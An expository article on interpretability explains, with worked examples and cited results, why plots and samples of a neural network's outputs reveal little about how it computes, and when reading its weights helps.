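# What plots of a neural network's outputs can and cannot show about how it computes

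## What a plot of outputs shows, and how many inputs it leaves out

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that takes a list of numbers and returns another. For an image classifier, the input is the brightness of every pixel and the output is a score for each possible label. For a language model, the input is text cut into numbered fragments called tokens, and the output is a score for every token that might come next. Engineers choose the function's general form, and a training procedure then adjusts a large set of numbers inside it, called weights, until the outputs on example data are good enough. The trained network often works very well without anyone knowing how, and the research field that tries to find out is called interpretability.

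An obvious way to examine a function is to vary its input, record the output, and plot the curve. Researchers do this with neural networks too, but a network commonly has thousands of inputs, while a parabola has one. Plotting also has a second difficulty, unrelated to the number of inputs, which even a very small network can demonstrate.

### Behaviour and mechanism in a network of two units

A network consists of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. According to the *Multilayer Perceptrons* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, the most popular choice for that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It computes max(0, z), where z is the sum, so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit's activation is the value it takes for a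 given input.

Cinar and Gaussier (2017), in a set of lecture slides, reproduce a standard example from the textbook *Deep Learning*. The network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should return 1 when exactly one of them is 1 (the "exclusive or" of logic). Two hidden units suffice:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
output = h₁ − 2h₂

For the input (1, 0) the activations are 1 and 0, and the output is 1. For (1, 1) they are 2 and 1, and the output is 0. In effect the network counts the inputs that are on and subtracts twice any excess over one.

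A different network does the same job:

g₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
g₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
output = g₁ + g₂

This network computes how far each input exceeds the other and adds the two results, without counting anything. Its outputs match the counting network's on all four input pairs.

The two networks have the same behaviour, meaning that they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They differ in mechanism, the internal steps and intermediate quantities that turn an input into an output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes a network's parameters (its weights and constants) as implementing an algorithm, a series of steps that transforms activations into an output.

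Whether the two networks match depends on the input space, the set of all inputs that a network can receive. If fractions are allowed, the counting network returns 1 at (0.5, 0.5), while the comparing network returns 0. So a claim that two networks "behave the same" is incomplete unless it specifies the inputs.

### Slices, averaged plots and projections

A plot on a page can show two inputs along its axes and the output as colour or height. For a function of 784 pixels, the common kinds of plot differ in how they treat the other 782 pixels.

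A slice varies the input along one or two directions and holds everything else fixed. For example, one might add increasing amounts of two fixed patterns to a photograph and colour each point of the plot by the label the classifier returns. The plot can depend heavily on the values held fixed. As x₁ goes from 0 to 1, the counting network's output rises from 0 to 1 if x₂ is 0, but falls from 1 to 0 if x₂ is 1. Both slices are accurate, but a reader who saw only one would get the effect of x₁ backwards for the other value of x₂.

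An averaged plot varies one or two inputs and averages the output over the rest. For example, a bank might plot the average output of its credit-scoring network against income. If we average the counting network's output over x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the plot is a flat line at one half. A network that ignored both inputs and always returned one half would produce the same line.

A projection places high-dimensional points on a plane. A typical example shows ten thousand images of handwritten digits as dots, coloured by the network's answer. Different points can land in the same place. For example, projecting the counting network's four inputs onto the x₁ axis puts (0, 0) and (0, 1) on the same spot, although their outputs differ.

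### Counting the inputs

A plot can avoid these losses when the network has only two inputs, because the whole function fits on the page. The number of possible cases grows quickly with more inputs. Images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, are 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 in total. If each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2^784 possible images, about 10^236. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a maximum input of 1,024 tokens. A prompt of 100 tokens can take 50,257^100 forms, about 10^470. A plot of 1,000 by 1,000 points uses only a million evaluations of the network.

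| Inputs | How many exist | Share that a million-point plot covers |
|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 images, black or white | about 10^236 | 1 in 10^230 |
| 28 × 28 images, 256 shades of grey | about 10^1,888 | 1 in 10^1,882 |
| Prompts of 100 tokens | about 10^470 | 1 in 10^464 |
| Prompts of 1,024 tokens | about 10^4,814 | 1 in 10^4,808 |

Faster computers make no practical difference. A computer running a billion billion evaluations every second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36 of them by now.

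Still, these counts do not prove that a plot misleads. If the function were a weighted sum of the 784 pixels plus a constant, 785 well-chosen evaluations would determine its output for every image. A tiny sample is a problem only to the extent that the function can vary between the sampled points in ways the sample doesn't show. How much a ReLU network can vary in this way depends on its size and shape.

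### From the size of the input space to reading the parameters

Before modern neural networks existed, Dijkstra (1969) argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing cannot cover a large input space. His example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. Trying all 2^54 cases, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that nobody can convincingly show such a device to be correct while treating it as a black box, and that the only hope lay in "taking the structure of the mechanism into account". Modern hardware, at a billion multiplications per second, could try all of his cases in about seven months, but no foreseeable hardware could try every possible 784-pixel image.

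Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar argument for neural networks in an informal note from June 2022, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. The volume of an input space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, which statisticians call the curse of dimensionality. They usually ask how a network can learn a function over so large a space without an exponential amount of data. Olah points out that people who study the network face the same problem, because they must understand the function without spending an exponential amount of time. He argues that every approach to interpretability must somehow overcome this problem, and he names three ways to do so.

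One way to avoid leaving out inputs is to study toy networks that have only a few. A blog post by Jane Street, a trading firm, plots the outputs of two-input ReLU networks as surfaces made of flat facets. This gives a full understanding of the toy networks, but it leaves open how much of that understanding applies to a network with thousands of inputs.

Another approach is to study the network near a single data point. Olah gives the example of saliency maps, which mark the pixels of one image to which the output is most sensitive. This is manageable because it ignores the rest of the input space, so a finding about one image may not hold for the next.

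Olah favours reading the parameters. A programmer who takes apart a compiled program without its source code can often work out what it does over an enormous range of inputs without tabulating the output for each. This is possible because the code is a short description of a very long table. A twenty-line sorting routine, for example, determines the result for every list it could be given. A network's parameters are also a finite description of everything the network does, so a person who understood them would not need the table. Olah extends the comparison to other parts of the network. The parameters correspond to the compiled program, the architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to the contents of memory, and a single neuron, or a direction in the space of activations, to a variable.

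A finite description of the network certainly exists, but the argument depends on whether people can understand it. The note acknowledges that size is an obstacle, since the largest language models of 2022 had hundreds of billions of parameters. Olah replies that operating systems are also very large and engineers often come to understand them, though he expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program. The curse of dimensionality also applies inside the network, because the activations form a high-dimensional space of their own. The investigator has to break that space into pieces that make sense separately, much as a reader of the line y = x + 5 has to know what x and y stand for. Many individual neurons are unsuitable as pieces because they respond to several unrelated things. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) returned to this problem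 and added the worry that there might be too many pieces to understand. He hoped that they fall into organised families, but he called the ideas in that essay extremely speculative.

Dijkstra's version of the argument shows a weakness in the analogy. He concluded that programmers must write programs in a form that people can follow, and that the finished object had to be "usefully structured". Training does not require a neural network to have such a structure. As Sharkey and colleagues note, developers design the training process and leave the mechanisms to emerge from it. So the size of the input space is a good reason to look at the parameters, but it does not guarantee that they will be legible.

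### The objection that only realistic inputs matter

Almost all of the 10^236 black-and-white images look like static. Nobody will ever show them to a digit classifier, so it seems odd to fault a plot for leaving them out. On this view, behaviour on inputs that resemble real ones is what matters, and those inputs may be few enough, or regular enough, to survey. Olah raises this objection himself and mentions that he was once quite invested in the approach.

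Measurements support the idea that realistic images vary along far fewer dimensions than they have pixel values. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated the intrinsic dimension of several image collections, which is roughly the number of independent ways an image can vary while remaining realistic. If the images lie on a surface of dimension d, the number of neighbours within a radius r of an image grows like r^d, so the researchers could estimate d from the distances between neighbouring images. The estimates ranged from 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 pixel values each, and from 7 to 13 for MNIST. As a check, the researchers applied the method to artificial images from a generator with ten free settings, and the estimates settled around ten.

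If those figures are right, the objection partly holds for small problems. Ten steps along each of seven directions makes ten million images, which a computer can easily process, although no page could display the results. The objection is much weaker for photographs. As Pope and colleagues observe, sampling just the corners of a d-dimensional cube takes 2^d measurements. For ImageNet, that is between 67 million and 9 trillion images, with only two settings per direction.

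The figures may also be too low. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) introduced a way to estimate dimension using diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. Very close to the surface of realistic images, the model's correction points straight back at the surface, so one can count the directions that lead off the surface and subtract them from the total to get its dimension. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) used this method and got about 97 dimensions for MNIST, at which the corners alone would number about 10^29. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and adds that later work found that the neighbour-distance method severely underestimates dimension. The dimension is still not settled. *A Survey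 and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight estimators on the digit 1, and seven gave values between about 8 and 15 while one gave 85.

Olah replies, without using an estimator, that realistic inputs for vision and language must still occupy a great many dimensions, though certainly fewer than all inputs do. If an arbitrary object enters a natural photograph from any side of the frame, the result is another realistic photograph. The choice of object, side and position already supplies many dimensions.

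For text, we can estimate this roughly. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) used a large language model to measure how predictable 925 Reddit stories were, and found an average of 2.56 nats of information per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Under regularity assumptions laid out in *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022), a source producing H nats per token has about e^(H·T) typical sequences of T tokens. For 100 tokens, that is roughly 10^111 passages of ordinary fiction.

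This figure is rough because the measured rate is an upper bound on the true one, the formula is exact only for very long texts, and the model used to measure the rate splits text into different tokens than GPT-2 does. But even half the rate would leave about 10^55 passages, while the plot has only a million points. Considering only realistic prompts therefore rules out almost all of the 10^470 possible inputs but still leaves far too many to survey.

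No one knows in advance which realistic inputs a network will receive. Dijkstra noted that his multiplier would perform practically none of its possible multiplications in its lifetime, but that its users needed all of them to be right because they didn't know in advance which ones they would use.

### Two separate claims

The counts so far support the claim that a plot shows little of a network's behaviour, because it samples almost none of the possible inputs, or even of the realistic ones. A separate claim, underdetermination, is that even the network's outputs on every possible input may not determine how it computes them.

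The two small networks above show that the claims are independent. There are only four possible combinations of inputs, so a table with four rows covers them all. A reader still can't tell from the table whether the network counts its inputs or compares them.

In real cases, a failure of coverage is easy to mistake for two mechanisms that produce the same behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues observe that image models can match people on a task while relying on different cues, for instance recognising an elephant by the texture of its hide where a person would go by its shape. A picture of an elephant's outline filled with another animal's skin could separate the model from the person by outputs alone. The original test left such pictures out, and adding them would fix the problem. But if the only possible inputs were 0 and 1, no extra inputs would separate the counting network from the comparing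 one. The size of the input space therefore bears directly only on the coverage claim, and the underdetermination claim needs its own evidence.

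## Why a smooth plot can hide structure

A plot that leaves out almost every input can still be a good guide if the network's output varies simply between the plotted points, as a weighted sum always does. But networks can compute much more complicated functions, and small examples with exact numbers show how a plot can miss their structure. The structure can cancel in an average, depend on a condition too rare to appear in any sample, lie along directions that randomly chosen axes almost always miss, or disappear when the plot reduces hundreds of dimensions to two.

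### Averaging cancels interactions

Suppose a function has 100 inputs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and returns the product of ten of them. The output is +1 when an even number of those ten are −1, and −1 when an odd number are. Computer scientists call this a parity function.

Suppose we vary nine of the ten relevant inputs and average the output over the remaining 91. Changing the tenth relevant input from +1 to −1, with everything else the same, reverses the sign of the output. The outputs therefore cancel in pairs, and the average is zero whatever values the nine inputs take. The same happens whenever we average over at least one of the ten relevant inputs, so every averaged plot that varies fewer than ten inputs is exactly flat. A plot that varies ten inputs is also flat unless they are the ten relevant ones, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten inputs from 100.

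Slices reveal somewhat more. In 4,005 of the 4,950 pairs of inputs (81%), neither input is relevant, so the slice is flat. In another 900 pairs, one input is relevant, and the output flips along one axis. In the remaining 45, both are relevant, and the output depends on whether the two agree. Someone plotting random slices would soon find one that isn't flat, but it would reveal at most two of the ten relevant inputs. It would also be an unreliable guide to their effect, because changing any one of the other relevant inputs flips every output in the slice.

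*Projection pursuit for discrete data* (Diaconis and Salzman, 2008) describes a data set whose structure is visible in only one of a very large number of possible summaries. The data set contains every string of zeros and ones that has an even number of ones in a certain group of positions. An analyst who doesn't know the group can pick any group of positions and measure the share of strings with an even number of ones there. For every group except the right one, that share is exactly half, just as it would be for the set of all strings. With 100 bits, there are about 10^30 groups to try. A formula in the same paper recovers the data exactly from the complete collection of these splits, but that collection has about as many members as there are possible strings.

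In real data, interactions usually cancel only in part. Diaconis and Salzman also analysed the last five syllables of 3,778 sentences in Plato's *Republic*, each syllable being long or short. At each of the first four positions, between 46% and 51% of the syllables are short, close to a coin flip. But the first two syllables differ from each other in 54.8% of the sentences, compared with an expected 49.8% if they were independent. Neighbouring syllables tend to alternate, and a plot of a single position could not show this.

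Cancellation can hide structure in an averaged plot, but some other tests of the outputs can still reveal it. For the product of ten inputs, we can record the output at any setting, then flip each of the 100 inputs in turn, restoring it before flipping the next. Exactly ten flips reverse the output, so 101 queries identify the relevant inputs. If we already know that the function is a product of some of its inputs, these queries fully determine it. Otherwise, we can try all 1,024 combinations of the ten while holding the other ninety fixed, though one of the ninety might still matter at a setting we haven't tried.

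### Rare conditions escape sampling

Hidden structure can be very hard to rule out. For example, a network might take 1,000 bits and return 1 if forty particular bits match a particular pattern, and 0 otherwise. A random input matches with probability 2^−40, or about one in 1.1 trillion, so a million random inputs have about a one-in-a-million chance of including a match.

Flipping bits one at a time doesn't help here, because from almost any starting point all 1,001 queries return 0. Averaged plots don't help much either. If we vary two of the forty bits and average over the rest, the output at the matching corner rises by 2^−38, about four trillionths, which is too small to see on a printed curve.

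Choosing queries more cleverly can't help much if nothing else hints at the pattern. Suppose someone has chosen the forty positions and the pattern at random. Every query returns 0 until the first match, so a strategy that adapts to earlier answers does no better than a list of queries written in advance. Each query has a 2^−40 chance of matching, so q queries succeed with probability at most q/2^40. An even chance of success therefore takes at least 2^39 queries, or about 550 billion. At a million queries per second, that takes about six days, which is feasible for a determined tester, but eighty bits would take about 19 billion years.

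The condition about hints matters because a hint can make the pattern much easier to find. If the output rose slightly with each matching bit, flipping the bits one at a time would reveal the whole pattern in 1,001 queries. A tester who knew that the pattern spelled an English phrase would have far fewer candidates to try. Nearly all the work is in finding the first match, because flipping each bit once in a matching input identifies all forty positions.

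A single ReLU unit is enough to produce this behaviour. Let m be the number of the forty bits that match. The unit needs a weight of +1 on each bit that the pattern requires to be 1, a weight of −1 on each bit that it requires to be 0, and a weight of zero on the other 960. With the right constant, its activation is

h = max(0, m − 39)

which is 1 when all forty bits match and 0 otherwise. Anyone who printed the weights would see forty nonzero numbers whose signs spell out the pattern. Reading 1,000 numbers thus replaces hundreds of billions of queries.

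Some programs are harder to read. A programmer could hide the pattern by storing only its cryptographic hash and comparing each input's hash with it. A cryptographic hash is a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the pattern but impractical to reverse. A reader would learn that a special case exists, but would still have to search for the input that triggers it.

### Random directions look gentle

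When inputs are continuous, as pixel brightnesses roughly are, a slice can start at one input and follow random directions. In high dimensions, the plot almost always looks much smoother along a random direction than along the steepest ones, even though choosing directions at random favours no part of the input.

The gradient of a function at a point is the direction of steepest increase, and its length, |g|, is the slope in that direction. Along any other direction the slope is |g| cos θ, where θ is the angle to the gradient. To find its typical size, write the random direction as a list of d coordinates whose squares add up to 1, with the first coordinate measured along the gradient. By symmetry each square averages 1/d. The squared slope therefore averages |g|²/d, and a typical slope is

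|g| / √d

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Along a typical random direction, the output changes about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) more slowly than along the gradient. Drawing more random directions hardly helps, because each has only about a 10^−23 chance of being even ten times steeper than typical.

Suppose a classifier's scores change at a steady rate, and its answer would switch after a distance of 1 along the gradient. Along a typical random direction, the answer would switch after a distance of about 388. If each pixel value runs from 0 to 1, that is the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one, so a random slice of any sensible width would show only one answer. A smooth random slice is therefore no evidence that trained classifiers lack such steep directions. Whether they have them has to be measured.

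Curvature behaves in a similar way. At a point where the gradient of a smooth function is zero, the function's shape nearby depends on how it curves. Mathematicians describe this with d perpendicular directions, called principal directions, and a curvature for each, κ₁ to κ_d. (These are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives.) Positive curvature means the function bends upward along that direction, and negative curvature means it bends downward. Moving a distance t along a direction with coordinates u₁ to u_d changes the function by approximately

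½ t² (κ₁u₁² + κ₂u₂² + … + κ_d u_d²)

The bracket is a weighted average of the principal curvatures, since the squared coordinates add up to 1. For a random direction, the weights are spread almost evenly, so the curvature along it is close to the plain average, with a standard deviation of √(2V/(d + 2)), where V is the variance of the principal curvatures.

Suppose a function has a saddle point with 1,000 principal directions, 600 with curvature +1 and 400 with curvature −1. The function falls along 400 perpendicular directions, but a random slice through the point almost always shows a bowl. The 1,000 curvatures have a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.96, so the curvature along a random direction has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.044. Zero is more than four standard deviations below that mean, so a random direction bends downward only a few times in a million.

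Plots of a network's loss can also hide structure. The loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and it depends on the weights. Researchers often plot it along two random directions in the space of weights, starting from the trained network. In *Visualizing High-Dimensional Loss Landscapes with Hessian Directions*, Böttcher and Wheeler (2022) showed that the expected curvature in such a plot is proportional to the mean curvature of the full loss surface. On average, a saddle therefore looks like a bowl if the mean curvature is positive, a dome if it is negative, and nearly level ground if it is close to zero.

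They checked this by simulating a saddle with 1,000 upward and 800 downward directions. Only about 0.5% of 10,000 random planes showed a saddle. The failure depends on the imbalance, since most random planes do show a saddle when there are 500 directions each way. The 2022 paper estimated that about 25% miss it, treating the two curvatures in the plane as independent. Böttcher and Wheeler (2024), in *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks*, put the share at about 30%. Even a plane that shows a balanced saddle understates its curvature. If all 1,000 curvatures are +1 or −1, the curvature along a random direction is typically about 22 times smaller.

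Trained networks gave the same kind of picture. Böttcher and Wheeler examined the loss of ResNet-56, an image classifier with 855,770 parameters, after training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. In a slice along random directions, training appeared to have ended at the bottom of a bowl. But the principal curvatures ranged from −16.4 to 5,007.9, and a slice along the two extreme directions showed a saddle. For DenseNet-121, a classifier with about 7 million parameters, the steepest downward direction led to a loss more than ten times lower than the lowest in the random slice, so the apparent bottom was not a minimum. This lower loss was on the training images. The loss on test images was large at the same point, so the network there was not a better classifier. Böttcher and Wheeler found these directions by differentiating the loss with respect to the weights, which requires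 access to the network's internals.

The result was derived for loss surfaces, but the algebra holds for any smooth function, including a network's output as a function of its input. A ReLU network's output consists of flat facets that meet at creases, so its curvature is zero on each facet and undefined at the creases. The curvature argument therefore applies to networks with smooth units, or to a ReLU network's output averaged over small neighbourhoods. The slope argument applies to ReLU networks without averaging, except at the creases.

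In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) reviewed results from statistical physics showing that, in random smooth functions, the ratio of saddles to minima grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A minimum requires every principal curvature to be positive, which becomes less likely as the number of dimensions grows. They then examined the loss surfaces of small networks trained on shrunken images and found that flat points with higher loss had more downward directions, as the theory predicts. These results are good reason to expect saddles in loss surfaces, but weaker evidence that saddles are common in a trained network's output as a function of its input, because that function is not random.

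### Most projections look alike

Projections have a different weakness, which is that very different collections of points can produce the same cloud on a line or a plane.

Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved that under suitable conditions most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian, meaning that they follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Meckes (2009), in *Approximation of Projections of Random Vectors*, states the conditions for projections onto a line. There are n points in d dimensions, with both numbers growing without limit, and there is some fixed number σ² such that:

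- nearly all the points have a squared length close to σ²d;
- nearly all pairs of points are close to perpendicular, in the sense that their inner product (the sum of the products of their coordinates) is small compared with d.

"Nearly all" means that the share of exceptions shrinks to zero, however strictly we define "close" and "small". Under these conditions, the histogram of the projected points approaches a normal distribution with standard deviation σ for most lines.

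A point's position along a random line is approximately normal, with a variance equal to the point's squared length divided by d. If two points are nearly perpendicular, their positions along the same random line are nearly independent. So when thousands of points have similar lengths and are nearly perpendicular to each other, their positions resemble thousands of independent draws from one normal distribution, however the points are otherwise arranged in the original space.

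If we code black as −1 and white as +1, each 784-pixel black-and-white image is a corner of a cube in 784 dimensions. Every corner has a squared length of exactly 784, and the inner product of two random corners is typically about 28 in size, or 3.6% of 784, so both conditions hold well. No corner is near the centre of the cube, yet a random projection of the corners is a bell curve that peaks at the centre.

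Colouring the dots by a function's output may not help. If we project the inputs of the ten-input product and colour each dot by its output, the +1 dots and the −1 dots typically form clouds whose difference is far too small to see.

Well-separated clusters can merge when projected onto a line. Suppose the data form two round clusters in 784 dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their centres are 10 apart. The clusters are clearly separate when projected onto the line that joins their centres. On a typical random line, the centres are only 10/√784, or about 0.36, apart, so the two clusters look like one.

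Dümbgen and Zerial (2011), in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, showed that conditions of this kind are both necessary and sufficient for most projections to approach a common shape. The points may vary in length, as long as the distribution of lengths converges, and the common shape is then a mixture of normal distributions with different spreads. For example, if half the points are twice as long as the rest, most projections show a single bell curve with heavier tails than a normal distribution, and the two groups don't appear as separate clusters. They warn against concluding that data are Gaussian merely because several projections look normal.

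The necessity result also implies that the effect does not occur in data that fail the condition. If points vary mainly along a few directions, many pairs are far from perpendicular, and different projections can look quite different. Raw images with brightness between 0 and 1 also fail the condition, because any two of them share a good deal of brightness. Subtracting the average image removes that shared part, but the remainder may still vary mostly along a few directions.

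The theorem describes a limit and gives little indication of how large d must be. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gives versions for fixed numbers of points and dimensions. Meckes extended the result to planes and to projections of slightly higher dimension, with an explicit bound on the distance from a normal distribution. For planes, one term of that bound shrinks only as 1/d^(1/11). At 150,528 dimensions that is a factor of only about three, so the bound guarantees little about any particular plot. In easy cases, such as the corners of a cube, the bell shape appears at much smaller d than the bound can guarantee.

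The theorem also covers most projections, not all. Analysts often choose their axes, for instance the directions along which the data vary most, and a chosen projection may well reveal structure. Diaconis and Salzman describe projection pursuit, in which a computer searches for the projections furthest from Gaussian. But a search can also find patterns that are due to chance. According to Dümbgen and Zerial, the discrepancy between a sample of n points and its population is at most of order √(k/n) for a typical projection from d dimensions onto k, but the bound over all projections is of order √(d/n). For 10,000 images of 784 pixels projected onto a plane, these bounds are 0.014 and 0.28, ignoring constant factors. An analyst who searches every projection therefore has to allow for chance patterns about twenty times larger than one who picks a projection at random does.

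### What a bound on the slope would license

All of these failures come from what a function might do where nobody has looked. A guarantee that the function is smooth would limit this. The simplest such guarantee is a bound L on the slope, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz bound:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × (distance from x to y), for all inputs x and y

If the Lipschitz constant L is 10 and two plotted points 0.01 apart have the same value, the function can't differ from that value by more than 0.05 anywhere on the line between them.

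For a classifier, the useful quantity is the gap between its highest score and the second highest. Suppose the gap between any two scores changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and the highest score leads by 5 at some image. Then the classifier gives the same answer for every image less than 5 units away, including images outside the plane of the plot. Sampling alone could not establish this, because it tests only finitely many images.

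With two inputs, such a bound can settle the classifier's answer throughout a region. A million points in a grid over a 10 by 10 square leave no point of the square further than about 0.007 from an evaluation. But in a space of many dimensions, most points are far from all the others. For images of 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, balls of radius r around a million evaluated images can cover the whole space only if their volumes add up to at least 1, the volume of the space. This requires r to be at least 6.7, so some images must be about 6.7 or more from every evaluated image. Even if the classifier's leading score were ahead by 5 at all million points, the bound would not determine its answer on those images.

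More evaluations barely lower this limit. The same calculation with a single ball gives a radius of 6.8, so the other 999,999 evaluations lower the limit by less than 2%. Halving it would take 2^784 (about 10^236) times as many evaluations. If realistic images occupied only ten dimensions, halving the gaps between evaluated points would take roughly 1,024 times as many evaluations, which is feasible. At 100 dimensions, it would take about 10^30 times as many, which is infeasible.

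The bound can be calculated from the network's weights. The steepest slope on a plot can't serve as the bound, because a random slice of a large colour image typically understates the steepest slope by a factor of about 388. A ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch a distance gives an upper limit on a plain ReLU network's slope. In a network of ten layers that can each at most double a distance, L is at most 2^10, or 1,024. The true maximum may be far lower, since the directions that one layer stretches most need not be the ones that the next layer stretches most. If 1,024 were the best available bound on how fast the gap between any two scores can change, a lead of 5 would guarantee the answer only within a distance of about 0.005.

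A modest bound on the slope also doesn't rule out the structures in the earlier examples. The unit that detects a forty-bit pattern never has a slope above √40, or about 6.3. The product of ten inputs, extended to all values between −1 and 1, never has a slope above √10, or about 3.2. A network whose slope never exceeds 10 could still contain both.

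## Whether complete knowledge of the outputs would reveal the mechanism

The failures described so far all came from inputs that nobody had tried. Having a machine's output for every possible input would remove that problem. In some settings, those outputs would still leave the mechanism almost entirely undetermined, while in others they would determine nearly every weight. The difference depends mainly on which inputs the machine accepts and how much the observer already knows about its construction.

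### Machines with hidden states

Edward Moore (1956), in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, imagined an observer who can press a machine's buttons and watch its output but can't open it. The machine has a finite number of internal states. Its current state determines the output, and its current state and the next button pressed determine the next state. Moore proved that for any finite experiment the observer performs, some other machine would have given the same results but would respond differently to a further test.

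Suppose a machine has one button and a lamp, and the lamp stays off through 1,000 presses. The machine might have a single state and never light the lamp. It might also have 1,002 states, count the presses, and light the lamp at the 1,001st.

If the number of states is limited, a finite set of tests can settle how a machine behaves on every sequence of presses. Suppose two machines have at most n states each, and the observer can reset them to their starting states. If their behaviour differs at all, it differs on some sequence of at most 2n − 1 presses, so trying every sequence of that length settles the behaviour on all longer ones. With two buttons and 20 states, there are 2^39 sequences to try, or about 550 billion. But a machine with only 100 bits of memory can have 2^100 states, and nobody could finish even one sequence of the required length.

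This theorem is about coverage, because the rival machines differ in behaviour. Another of Moore's results bears on underdetermination. He showed that among machines that can get from any state to any other, all those with the same behaviour share a unique smallest version, in which no two states are interchangeable. Complete behaviour therefore determines the smallest machine that could produce it, but the machine in the box may be larger. For example, a machine whose lamp never lights could still count every press without using the count.

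### Block's lookup table

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that holds a conversation without working out what anything means. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's contributions are sensible. They might decide what is sensible by asking how one person, Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha, would reply. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and prints its second sentence. When the user types again, the machine narrows the list to conversations that begin with all three sentences.

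Block held that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. A reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. The dispute is about what intelligence is, but on either view the table and Aunt Bertha can reach the same replies by different steps, so the replies underdetermine the steps that produced them.

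The table would be too large to build. Block took an estimate of 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words, supposed arbitrarily that 10^15 of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences per conversation. That gives 10^1,500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block argued that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was refuting a claim about the concept of intelligence. He suggested ways to shrink the table, such as a vocabulary of 850 words or a branching tree that stores shared openings once, but admitted that these only delay the point at which it becomes too large.

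Block's answer works for a claim about concepts, but the size of the table matters to anyone studying a real network. A network with ten billion weights can't store 10^1,500 conversations, so if it replied sensibly in all of them, it would have to be computing its replies more compactly. But this inference relies on the size of the network, which is a fact about the inside. Block made a similar point about a revised definition of intelligence, which required a system to reply sensibly while avoiding this kind of combinatorial explosion. He said that anyone who accepts the revision has already conceded that internal processing matters.

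Ruling out the table also leaves many mechanisms of reasonable size. In another of Block's examples, an engineer wants a machine to draw inferences from English sentences. The machine could apply rules to the English directly, or translate each sentence into a logical notation and then apply simpler rules. Neither design needs an enormous table, and both could draw the same inferences.

### Reordering and rescaling hidden units

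Some changes to a neural network's weights don't change its outputs at all. If we swap two hidden units in a layer, along with all their weights, the next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order. A layer of 1,000 units has about 10^2,567 possible orders.

ReLU units allow another change. For any positive number c, max(0, cz) equals c × max(0, z). A unit with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 therefore contributes

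3 × max(0, 2x) = 6 × max(0, x)

and a unit with weights 6 and 1 contributes the same. As *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out, reordering works whatever function the units apply, but rescaling fails for functions such as tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. A tanh unit allows only a reversal of sign: since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), we can reverse all its incoming and outgoing weights together, including its constant.

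Reordering or rescaling the units hardly affects the mechanism. Reordering is like renaming the variables in a program, and rescaling is like switching from metres to centimetres. These changes can still mislead someone who inspects the network's internals carelessly. For example, the same unit has an activation of 2 or 6 at x = 1 depending on an arbitrary choice of scale.

### Linear networks can change inside while their outputs stay fixed

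The freedom is much greater in a network whose units apply no ReLU or other nonlinear function. With two layers of weights, written as tables of numbers W₁ and W₂, the hidden activations are W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. For any table Q that has an inverse,

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁

so Q can mix the hidden activations in any reversible way, and the second layer can undo the mixing.

For example, suppose a network adds two numbers, with x₁ in one hidden unit and x₂ in the other. We can gradually rotate the pair of activations and adjust the outgoing weights to compensate. After we rotate them by 45 degrees, one unit holds (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and the other holds (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and the output depends only on the second unit. The output has equalled x₁ + x₂ throughout, but the network now stores the two numbers' difference and sum instead of each number separately.

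Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every weight setting that lets a two-layer linear network solve a given training task as well as possible. In a simulated random walk through these settings, the hidden activations changed continuously while the outputs stayed fixed. Among these settings, the researchers could even choose weights for which the hidden activations, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant.

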